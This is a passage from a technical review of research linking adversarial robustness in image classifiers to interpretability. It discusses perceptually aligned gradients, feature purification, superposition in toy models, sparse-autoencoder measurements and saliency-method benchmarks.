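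Two later theorems extend parts of this argument to other models. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows that adversarial training of two-layer ReLU networks implicitly penalises a sum of absolute values, like the ‖w‖₁ above, and that this makes their saliency maps sparse. The maps converge to a sparse map as ε approaches zero, whereas ordinary training, with ε exactly zero, gives a noisy one. A very weak attack may be enough to produce sparse maps because many networks fit the training data equally well, and training against the attack favours those with sparse gradients. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds a threshold for ε in a different model with two feature weights. The trained classifier uses both features below the threshold, but one weight drops to exactly zero above it.

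The main objection concerns the data in Tsipras and colleagues' model, where the classes overlap and most inputs really are more likely to belong to the other class after the attack. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that these inputs aren't proper adversarial examples, because an attack should not change the correct answer. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification, because images of different classes in standard collections lie far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. On this view, the lost accuracy is a failing of current training methods. If so, better methods might give short explanations without losing accuracy, although a proof that a suitable classifier exists doesn't provide a way to train it.

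The model's explanation of why accuracy falls has held up better. In the models studied in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026), the trade-off comes entirely from non-robust features and would not exist without them. How much this matters in practice depends on how common such features are, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports finding them widely in medical data. The model does not cover attacks like Nakkiran's, which *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes from attacks that use non-robust features.

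### Gradients that follow the image manifold

Tsipras and colleagues also published pictures in which the gradients of robust networks trace the edges of objects. Sparsity alone doesn't explain this, since a gradient made up of a few scattered pixels would be just as sparse. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation based on the geometry of images.

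Almost every grid of pixel values looks like static. The ones that look like photographs are thought to lie on a much thinner surface, called the data manifold. A small change to a photograph either follows this surface, and the result still looks like a photograph, or leaves it, as faint speckle does. The gradient likewise splits into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. Srinivas and colleagues call a model relatively off-manifold robust if random noise that leaves the surface changes its output much less than unrestricted noise does.

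They prove that, for very small noise, this property is equivalent to having a gradient that lies almost entirely along the surface. A small change u alters the output by roughly the product of u and the gradient, so the average squared effect of noise is proportional to the squared length of whatever part of the gradient it can reach:

$$\frac{\text{effect of off-manifold noise}}{\text{effect of all noise}} = \frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

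If realistic images lay along the horizontal axis, the vertical entry of the gradient (3, 4) would account for 16/25, or 0.64, of the gradient's squared length. Training that shrank the vertical entry to 1 would lower this share to 0.1. The most damaging small perturbation of a given length follows the gradient, so an attacker facing a model trained this way has to make a change that looks mostly like a realistic edit.

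Srinivas and colleagues argue informally that robust training produces such gradients, which the equivalence itself does not show. A penalty on the gradient applies to both its on-manifold and off-manifold parts. A classifier needs the on-manifold part to tell real images apart, but shrinking the off-manifold part does not reduce accuracy, so the off-manifold part should shrink first. If the penalty keeps growing, it should eventually shrink the on-manifold part too, and accuracy should fall.

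They tested this with ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 at many levels of robustness, using several training methods. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, gave them an estimate of the manifold. To score the gradients, they compared them with the directions in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change an image to make it more typical of realistic images. Their results fall into three regimes:

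| Regime | Response to off-manifold noise | Response to on-manifold noise | Clean accuracy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Strong | Strong | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Weak | Strong | High | Closest to the generator's |
| Excessive robustness | Weak | Weak | Low | Less like the generator's |

The same rise and fall appeared on a small-format version of ImageNet. More robustness therefore makes gradients more readable only up to a point, after which both readability and accuracy decline. It isn't possible to tell from a single robust-accuracy score which side of the peak a network is on, because the standard benchmarks don't separate on-manifold from off-manifold changes.

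The interpretability measure is again the readable gradient, but Srinivas and colleagues scored the pictures with LPIPS instead of asking people to rate them. LPIPS computes similarity from the activations of an older image network, and earlier work had found that it matches human judgements well. They also used the generator as a substitute, because ideally they would have compared the gradients with those of the Bayes-optimal classifier. This is the most accurate classifier anyone could build with full knowledge of how the data arise, and they named the middle regime after it.

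They prove that this ideal classifier's gradient lies on what they call the signal manifold, the part of the image that carries information about the label. For a dog in a randomly chosen setting, the signal is the dog and the rest is a distractor. They hypothesise that gradients are readable exactly when they lie on this manifold. The hypothesis works only if people can see the signal, as Tsipras and colleagues' model shows. Every weak input in that model carries information about the label, so all of them belong to the signal, and the ideal classifier spreads its gradient over thousands of them and is easy to fool. Ilyas and colleagues' experiments with misleading labels suggest that people can't see all of the signal in CIFAR-10.

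*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes a different geometric cause. It argues that adversarial examples arise because the set of images a network accepts as examples of a concept has far too many dimensions. Images sampled from the set that the image-and-text network CLIP accepts as "a photo of a bedroom" look like noise to people. The paper finds that more robust networks have lower-dimensional sets. This fits the idea that robustness brings networks closer to human perception, and the evidence doesn't rely on readable gradients.

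Readable gradients also create a security risk. In a model inversion attack, an attacker uses a network's gradients to reconstruct the faces of people in its training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that more robust face-recognition models generally leak more, and that the gradients of adversarially trained ones trace eyes, noses and mouths during the attack. Gradients that follow recognizable features make saliency maps useful to auditors, but they also help attackers recover private faces.

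### Feature purification

None of these results describes what happens to the units inside a network. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, followed the weights of a two-layer ReLU network through training. They assume that each input is a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary of d perpendicular directions, plus noise, and that the label depends on a weighted sum of the active patterns. Suppose d is 10,000 and about 27 patterns are active at a time, which is within the range their theorems cover. Leaving out constant factors, training then proceeds as follows:

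1. At the random start, some units happen to lean slightly more towards one dictionary pattern than towards the others. Training amplifies this lead until each of these units responds mainly to its own pattern.
2. Each training step also adds a little of every other pattern to the unit, because the weighted sum of all patterns correlates with the label on average. The unit ends up with its own pattern at full strength plus a "dense mixture", in which each of the others has a strength of about 27/10,000.
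3. The mixture hardly matters on clean inputs. Only 27 of its 10,000 parts meet an active pattern, and their small effects partly cancel. Ordinary training therefore never removes it, even with unlimited data.
4. An attacker can push the input slightly along all 10,000 patterns at once, with signs chosen so that the effects add up. Per unit of length, this moves the mixture's response about √d = 100 times as much as a clean input does, and the network's robust accuracy falls to nearly zero.
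5. Adversarial training includes such inputs, so the mixture now raises the loss and training removes it. The weights barely change overall, but robust accuracy becomes nearly perfect.

The damaging direction depends on the data rather than the random initialization, which would explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another. Purification should also make saliency maps cleaner. In a two-layer network of this kind, the input gradient is the sum of the active units' weights, so removing the mixtures from those weights leaves only the few patterns present in the input.

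The main measure of interpretability here is whether each unit stands for one pattern. People can name such a unit only if they recognise its dictionary pattern, and the theory does not establish that they would. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the weights change little and that, if the training attack is good enough, no perturbation of the permitted size succeeds. This implies that the mixtures no longer affect the output, but they do not prove that every unit ends up exactly pure. Their proof also simplifies training by raising the units' thresholds on a fixed schedule and starting adversarial training from an ordinarily trained network.

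In this setting, a robust model does not always have a shorter explanation. Tsipras and colleagues' robust classifier was linear and used a single input, but Allen-Zhu and Li prove that no linear classifier can be robust on the data they study. For inputs of length about 1, perturbations of length around 0.01 defeat any linear classifier, whereas a suitable network can withstand perturbations of length up to nearly 0.19. The network needs its thresholds to ignore small signals, so the robust model is more complicated as a whole even though its individual units are cleaner. A researcher who counts nameable units and one who wants the simplest overall rule could therefore disagree about whether robust training had helped.

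Experiments on real images agree with parts of the theory. In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to over 42%, while clean accuracy fell from over 80% to over 65%. Most units' weights changed little, but pictures of what they respond to changed from a car mixed with other patterns to a plain car. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves a related result for another data model. If the network can learn every training sample, adversarial training aligns at least one unit with the true feature, and the network barely memorises noise.

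Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that adversarial training cleans the features a network already has, rather than learning new robust ones or discarding old non-robust ones. By contrast, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that adversarially trained toy models drop non-robust features altogether. If training mostly cleans features, much of what researchers have learned about an ordinary network's units should carry over to a robust version, but if it discards features, they may have to study the robust version from scratch.

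## Experiments on superposition in toy models and image networks

Allen-Zhu and Li assume that the patterns in the input are perpendicular, so a network can give each pattern its own direction. A network in superposition has too few dimensions for this, so some directions must overlap. Some interpretability researchers suspect that this overlap is a major cause of adversarial examples. If so, removing it would serve both fields, because the overlap also makes networks hard to interpret.

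### How overlap gives an attacker leverage

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to copy their input through a layer too narrow to hold it. The input x lists the values of n features, most of which are zero at any one time. The network compresses them into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx \qquad\qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

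Column wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the narrow layer. Before the network adds the bias b and applies the ReLU, output i is the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by the dot product of its direction and wᵢ.

With five features, two dimensions and inputs that are zero 90% of the time, the trained network arranges the features like the corners of a regular pentagon. If each direction has length 1, every feature has an overlap of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the five sums are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, and a bias of about −0.3 removes the two small positive ones but also makes the first output somewhat too low. So the network copies its input fairly well as long as few features are active at once.

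An attacker can change all the inputs at once, each in whichever direction pushes output i the same way. Ignoring the ReLU and the bias, a perturbation of Euclidean length ε can move output i by at most

$$\varepsilon\,\|W^{\top}w_i\|$$

The vector Wᵀwᵢ lists the overlaps of feature i with every feature, including itself. Without superposition, it has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so its length is 1 and the attacker's best option is to change only input i. If 100 features of length 1 are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to 100/20 = 5, so the length is √5, or about 2.24, and a perturbation of the same size can change the model's output for feature i more than twice as much. Only a fifth of the perturbation's squared length falls on input i. The rest is spread over 99 unrelated inputs, which change by about 0.09ε each. This could be one reason adversarial perturbations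 look like noise to people.

The calculation overstates how much an attacker can change outputs that are switched off, because the bias keeps them at zero unless the perturbation is large enough. When Elhage and colleagues attacked their networks on very sparse inputs, gradient attacks often failed because the ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time, a form of gradient masking. They instead used W to calculate the best attack on each feature, then chose the most damaging one. With perturbations a tenth as long as the average input, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data would not necessarily reduce this vulnerability, since superposition can be the best solution for sparse inputs even with unlimited data.

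Elhage and colleagues were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition matters for adversarial examples in practice, but noted that it would explain several known facts. Robust networks would be less accurate because they represent fewer features, and they might be easier to interpret for the same reason. Attacks would transfer between networks that arrange their features in similar ways. In a brief test, adversarial training reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the perturbations were 80% as long as the input.

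### Changing sparsity and robustness in toy networks

Gorton and Lewis (2025) make the fullest case for the hypothesis in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They used the same kind of network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and trained 30 versions in which the probability that a feature is active ranged from 1 down to 0.1. Networks trained on sparser data put more features into each dimension. They attacked each network by adding a little noise and then taking one gradient step, again with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition. When they used Elhage and colleagues' calculated attacks instead, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

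Gorton and Lewis directly controlled the sparsity of the data, which affects more than superposition. They argue that this confound should work against their result, because sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs and so give an attack fewer paths through the network. In one exception to the trend, vulnerability dropped when the features settled into opposite pairs, so the amount of superposition can't be the only factor.

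They then trained new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given level of sparsity, adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. This comparison is cleaner than the one across sparsity levels because the data were the same. In the two networks they examined most closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

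The toy experiments show that adversarial training reduces superposition, but not that this reduction makes the networks robust. The adversarially trained networks were often harder to fool than one would predict from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are more robust than others. Adversarial training could also help in ways unrelated to overlap between features, for example by making the biases more negative so that they block larger perturbations.

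### Overlap between classes

A network that copies its input has no labels, so it can't misclassify anything. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues instead built a toy classifier in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026). Each input number counts as evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses the evidence into m dimensions and computes a score for each of k classes. An attack succeeds only if it changes the prediction without changing the correct label, which is recomputed from the perturbed input. This avoids the objection to Tsipras and colleagues' model, in which the attack can change which label is most likely.

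To raise the score of a target class t over that of the correct class s, the best perturbation of a given length points along

$$W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

where W_e is the matrix that compresses the input and w_t and w_s are the directions from which the network reads the two scores. The perturbations that projected gradient descent found were nearly parallel to this direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. The match is less informative than it seems, because in a linear network this direction is simply the gradient that the attack follows. It would hold without superposition too. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out, the formula alone does not establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

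Stevinson and colleagues provide better evidence by varying the amount of superposition. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With five dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for 20. Part of this drop may come from having more classes to confuse, since robust accuracy also fell in networks without superposition, from 98.7% with two classes to 92.0% with five. But the number of classes can't explain why a network with ten classes in five dimensions had a robust accuracy of 87.2%, while one with only eight classes in two dimensions had 11.1%.

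The toy classifier may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When correlations forced all the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% did. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to non-robust features that different networks learn from the same data. In the toy classifier, the data also affect transfer, but they do so by determining which features overlap. On this account, the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another.

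Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a bottleneck before the class scores of vision transformers, a widely used type of image network. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the perturbation pushed the score of every class, leaving out the original class and the target. They compared this with the overlaps between the class directions. A high correlation means that the overlaps predict which unrelated classes the attack disturbs. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value allowed to change by 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, they found:

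| Bottleneck dimensions, for ten classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images | Robust accuracy | Correlation between overlaps and attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

The last column supports their account of how attacks work when the bottleneck is tight. The robust accuracies support the hypothesis much less. Widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten removed most of the overlap between classes, yet robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 percentage points. In the toy classifier, one dimension per class was enough to stop every attack, but the vision transformer still got 86% of attacked images wrong. Stevinson and colleagues note that accuracy on degraded images rose with clean accuracy while robust accuracy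 barely moved. They conclude that the vulnerability isn't simply due to limited capacity. The same figures show that overlap between classes affects the form of an attack far more than its chance of success. Features in earlier layers may still overlap, but this experiment did not measure that.

A network can also develop a bottleneck that nobody designed. When Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between overlaps and attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but do not claim that it is necessary, and suggest that it may matter most when capacity is limited.

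### Sparse autoencoders on robust and attacked networks

Researchers don't know the true features of a real network, so they can't measure the overlaps exactly or set the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they therefore couldn't test whether reducing superposition makes a real network robust. Instead, they tested whether making a network robust reduces superposition, using networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one ordinary and three adversarially trained against perturbations of up to length 1, 3 or 5. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations, allowing 8, 16 or 32 features to be active at once. At each limit, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

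Gorton and Lewis argue that a lower SAE error suggests less superposition, because more superposition means more features to model and more interference that can be mistaken for real activity. They recognise that this is a proxy, but say they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error. One possibility is that a robust network ignores many faint patterns, so its activations vary along fewer directions. An SAE could then reconstruct them from a few features even if those features overlapped heavily. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations before training the SAEs, which removes differences in scale but not in complexity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also notes that the proxy has untested confounds.

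They also counted how many SAE features were active on clean and attacked images. Under projected gradient descent, the average rose from 126 to 351 in the network's last stage and from 73 to 101 in the stage before it. In September 2025 they corrected a plotting error that had exaggerated the differences in their graph. An attack that works by pushing many overlapping features should have this effect. But the one-step fast gradient attack, which also fools ordinary networks, left the last-stage count almost unchanged at 128, so the count doesn't reliably reveal an attack.

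A high count of active features could also mean that the SAE describes unfamiliar activations badly. Stevinson and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of a version of CLIP, the image-and-text network, with an SAE's reconstruction of them. They used attacked images that CLIP had classified correctly before the attack. In three of the four layers they tested, accuracy on these images was still only 1 or 2%, and in the last layer it rose to 11%. The SAEs had therefore preserved most of what made the attacks work. This makes SAE features a reasonable way to study attacks, but it doesn't show that each additional active feature comes from interference.

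It is also unclear which network Gorton and Lewis studied. They call it a ResNet18 and say that its four stages have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions. Those are the widths of a ResNet50, while a standard ResNet18 has 64, 128, 256 and 512. Their SAEs have eight features per dimension, so the dictionary for the last stage would hold 16,384 features for a ResNet50 and 4,096 for a ResNet18. The comparison between robust and ordinary networks could still be valid if they all had the same design, but the error makes it harder to reproduce the work or compare it with other results for the same architecture.

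Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different result with another SAE measure. They calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many images, and from these shares an effective number of features:

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4, but if one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of units in the layer gives the paper's measure of superposition. On toy networks, where the measure could be checked against the weights, the correlation was 0.94.

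If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce F. In their experiments, it sometimes increased F, depending on task difficulty and network size. On small images of digits and clothing, F rose by up to a factor of two when the network had to distinguish only two classes, but fell by up to 60% with ten. The number of effective features fell in single-layer networks with eight units and rose in those with 512. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep layers. The increase disappeared in a version of the network a quarter as wide.

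These results count against the claim that robustness always requires fewer features, but they don't rule out that overlap between features affects robustness. F measures how evenly a network spreads its activation over SAE features, not the angles between them. A network could represent more features and still arrange them in a way that helps an attacker less. Bereska and colleagues also warn that F depends on how they train the SAE and is useful for comparisons rather than as a literal count.

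### Fewer features or better-separated features

A robust network may be easier to read because its features overlap less, or because it represents fewer of them. Less overlap lets a researcher see the same information more clearly. With fewer features, the network is easier to describe partly because it no longer responds to some of what was in the image. People may count this as a gain in interpretability if the lost features were meaningless to them, but it is less helpful if those features were medically useful patterns that nobody had yet learned to recognise.

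The evidence from Gorton and Lewis does not distinguish between the two cases. Features per dimension is the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions divided by m, so it falls whenever a network drops a feature. The average overlap also falls if it covers all 100 features, because a dropped feature has a direction of length zero and overlaps with nothing. SAE error could fall in either case.

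In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Adam Elimadi argues that adversarially trained networks drop features. He used the same toy network but designated 30 of the 100 features as robust and 70 as non-robust before training. At all four sparsity levels he tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. The ordinary network dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels, so adversarial training caused the network to drop those features there.

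The exact match is less surprising given how Elimadi constructed the data. He multiplied the robust features by 6.0 and the non-robust ones by 0.2, and limited the attacker's perturbations to a tenth of the average input's length. Judging from his published code, about three robust features are active at a time at the highest sparsity, each with a value near 5.7, so the average input has a length of about 9.4 and the attacker's limit is about 0.94. The seven or so active non-robust features have a combined length of only about 0.5. An attacker could erase all of them with just over half of this limit, but could reduce a single robust feature by only about a sixth with the full limit.

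The training objective favours the same outcome. It penalises squared errors, so failing to reconstruct a non-robust feature adds only (0.2/6.0)², or 1/900, as much to the loss as failing to reconstruct a robust one. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training discards features that are easy to erase and add little to the loss when omitted, but not that the non-robust features of real images are like this. Ilyas and colleagues' definition also depends on labels, which Elimadi's data don't have. Elimadi acknowledges that his version is only an approximation and that the networks can be sensitive to the ratio of the two amplitudes.

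His simpler experiment, in which all 100 features had the same amplitude, avoids this problem, and the adversarially trained network still dropped more features than the ordinary one. But Elimadi chose the range of sparsity, from 0.78 to 0.90, because the effect appears consistently there. At 0.7 or below, both networks dropped most features, and at 0.98 or above, both kept all of them.

Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more harmful overlaps than the ones the network kept. This claim needs checking because the paper defines the overlaps by the matrix WWᵀ, which in his network is 20 by 20 and compares the dimensions of the narrow layer. The overlaps between the 100 features are in WᵀW, which is 100 by 100. This may only be a mistake in the notation, but the printed formula can't give one value for each feature. It is also unclear what the direction of a dropped feature means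 when its length is below 0.01. Neither problem affects the count of dropped features.

In a layer of fixed width, better separation eventually requires dropping features. If N features of length 1 are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the attacker's leverage is √(N/20). Starting from 100 features, halving this leverage means dropping 75, and removing superposition altogether means dropping 80. The loss could be much larger in wide layers, because the number of sparse features that a layer can store in superposition may grow exponentially with its width. Superposition fits fewer extra features when the network has to compute them rather than just store them. For certain families of logical tasks, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports an upper limit on the number of features that grows roughly with the square of the width, which is still far more than one feature per dimension.

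Gorton and Lewis conclude that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, the trade-off between robustness and capability is unavoidable. This is true only if the network can't grow. With more dimensions, it can separate its features without losing any, and the gains Bereska and colleagues found in wide networks suggest that robust networks can use the extra width. Widening a network may not require more parameters. The *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* survey describes an experiment in which Kong and colleagues split each unit into several units with fewer connections, keeping the number of non-zero weights the same. On logical tasks, fewer units responded to unrelated features and accuracy improved.

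## Experiments that train for robustness and then measure interpretability

Most tests of the link between robustness and interpretability compare how easily people can understand an ordinarily trained network and an adversarially trained one, without trying to measure superposition. The results depend heavily on what researchers compare. Adversarial training makes raw gradients much easier to read, but it does little to improve the results of several better saliency methods, and it seems to leave the network with units that detect simpler things than objects.

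### Readable gradients and reconstructed images

Tsipras and colleagues drew attention to the subject with pictures of the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. They clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest, but did not otherwise clean up the pictures. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like static, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed the edges of the digit or animal. The perturbations used in training were small. On Restricted ImageNet the ℓ∞ limit was 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than the 0.007 that caused a network to label the panda a "gibbon".

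Tsipras and colleagues also attacked the trained networks with much larger perturbations than they had used in training. The images that fooled the ordinary networks still looked like noisy versions of the originals, but those that fooled the robust networks often looked like members of another class. This makes gradient masking a less likely explanation for the robustness, because following an uninformative gradient shouldn't turn one recognisable object into another. The team judged the images by eye and described the work as "only exploratory".

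The effect also occurs outside adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by adding random noise to many copies of the input and taking the most common answer.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked inside the network, at the activations R(x) in the last layer before the output. They took two unrelated images, x₁ and x₂, and altered the first until its activations nearly matched those of the second:

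$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta}\, \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

A photo of a dog can be altered so that an ordinary ResNet-50 gives it almost the same activations as a photo of a fish, even though it still looks like a dog. When the procedure was applied to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the altered image came to look like the fish. This worked even for images from classes the robust network had never seen, which suggests that its activations encode more than the nine classes it was trained to distinguish. Ilyas and colleagues had used the same procedure to build their training set of robust features.

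Engstrom and colleagues then altered images to make a single number in R(x) as large as possible. With the robust network, maximising the same number produced the same recognisable pattern, such as stripes or red limbs, whatever the starting image. Ordinary networks usually give meaningless pictures in this test, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking images, which makes it hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network and how much from the constraints. The robust network doesn't need these constraints, so its pictures are better evidence of what it computes, a gain in faithfulness as well as appearance. However, it was less accurate on unaltered Restricted ImageNet images, at 92.4% compared with 98.0% for the ordinary network.

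Most of this evidence consists of pictures, although Engstrom and colleagues chose many of the examples at random. Their main quantitative result is a curve showing how closely the altered image's activations can match the target for a given limit on how much the image changes. For the robust network, a close match required changes much larger than the length of 3 used in training. The curve does not measure whether people recognise the resulting image, and it is partly another measure of robustness, since adversarial training is meant to stop small changes to the image from having large effects.

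*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of what adversarial robustness can teach about deep learning, notes that claims about robust networks' alignment with human vision rest mostly on visualisations, and calls for tests with human subjects. Another alternative to judging by eye is to measure similarity with a second network. In *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, Boychev (2023) compared reconstructed images with the originals using the activations of Inception V3, an image classifier, and reported that the robust models' features were closer to the real ones. But Inception V3 is also a neural network, and it may respond to patterns that people can't see.

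### Testing whether gradients mark the important pixels

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, tested gradients without relying on visual inspection, partly because a map's appearance can mislead. Guided backpropagation, for example, produces crisp maps that turned out to be partial copies of the image, unrelated to the network's decision.

Their main test, called Remove and Retrain, has four steps:

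1. Use a trained network's gradients to rank the pixels of every CIFAR-10 image by importance.
2. Replace the top 10% of the pixels in each image with a constant value, and do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train new networks on each set of damaged images and measure their test accuracy.
4. Repeat this with a random ranking, and score the gradients by how much more accuracy their ranking destroys.

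Suppose removing half the pixels at random lowers accuracy from 74% to 65%, while removing the half with the largest gradients lowers it to 55%. The extra ten points are evidence that large gradients mark important pixels. The network is retrained on the damaged images before its accuracy is measured, because otherwise it might fail only because they look strange. In a companion test, Keep and Retrain, Kim and colleagues removed the pixels ranked least important instead, so a better ranking should preserve more accuracy.

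The scores rose with the strength of the attack used in training, except for the plain gradient of networks trained against ℓ2 attacks in the Keep and Retrain test. Multiplying the gradient by the image gave better scores than the gradient alone. With the same exception, accuracy on unmodified test images fell almost steadily as the scores rose, and Kim and colleagues concluded that adversarial training trades accuracy for interpretable gradients. Training against ℓ2 attacks was better for finding the most important pixels at a given accuracy, and training against ℓ∞ attacks was better for finding the unimportant ones.

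These results are good evidence that robust networks' gradients highlight informative parts of the image, but weaker evidence that they correctly describe the network. Kim and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the gradient reflects the network's internal representation, but the test measures the accuracy of new networks, not the one that produced the gradients. For example, a network might recognise ships only by a faint pattern in the water. A faithful map would mark the water, but it would get a low score because new networks could still learn to recognise ships from their hulls after the water was removed. Conversely, a map that always marked the most visible object would score well even if the network ignored that object.

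The trade-off may also be specific to the training method and the small networks. Without adversarial training, their CIFAR-10 network reached 73.6% accuracy, about 22 percentage points below the ordinary network that Mądry and colleagues trained two years earlier.

### Which saliency methods benefit

The raw gradient is one of the crudest saliency methods, so improving it might not help people who already use a better one. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) tested nine methods on five pairs of ImageNet networks. Each pair had an ordinary network and one of the same design trained against ℓ2 perturbations of length up to 3.

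The methods fall into three families. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP use gradients with respect to the pixels, and the last two combine gradients from many versions of the image. CAM and GradCAM show where the last convolutional layer is active, weighting each channel by how much it contributes to the predicted class. The other four (RISE, LIME, Meaningful Perturbation and Extremal Perturbation) cover or blur parts of the image and record how the output changes.

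Nourelahi and colleagues used 2,000 images per pair, all of which both networks had classified correctly, and compared the maps with boxes that people had drawn around the main object. In the pointing game, a map is correct if its highest value falls inside the box. In the localisation test, a box drawn around the map's bright area must overlap the human one by more than half, measured as their shared area divided by the total area they cover. Averaging their published scores over the five pairs gives these percentages:

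| Method | Localisation, ordinary | Localisation, robust | Pointing game, ordinary | Pointing game, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 42.2 | 51.9 | 72.5 | 84.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 44.1 | 45.8 | 79.2 | 85.3 |
| SHAP | 39.3 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 85.2 |
| CAM (three pairs only) | 66.7 | 68.5 | 90.9 | 89.4 |
| GradCAM | 62.1 | 62.5 | 85.2 | 85.5 |
| RISE | 50.9 | 62.6 | 91.8 | 91.1 |
| LIME | 45.9 | 45.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |
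| Meaningful Perturbation | 33.8 | 29.4 | 72.8 | 67.5 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 60.6 | 57.5 | 90.8 | 88.6 |

All three gradient methods did better on robust networks on average, though not for every network. With integrated gradients, the robust AlexNet's localisation score was about seven points lower than the ordinary AlexNet's. CAM and GradCAM changed little. Three of the four covering methods did slightly or clearly worse on robust networks.

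Surprisingly, RISE's localisation score rose in all five pairs, and by more than the plain gradient's. The settings may be part of the reason. Nourelahi and colleagues tuned the covering methods separately for each network, and chose a mask size of 6 or 7 for the ordinary networks but 3 or 4 for the robust ones. A smaller value produces coarser masks and therefore broader bright areas, which could fit a box better even on the same network. RISE shows no gain on the pointing game, which doesn't depend on the size of the bright area.

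For locating the object in an image, changing the saliency method helps more than changing the network. GradCAM on an ordinary network finds the object 62.1% of the time, compared with 51.9% for the plain gradient on a robust network. Using GradCAM also does not reduce classification accuracy, whereas the robust ResNet-50 in the study classified 56.3% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.2% for the ordinary one.

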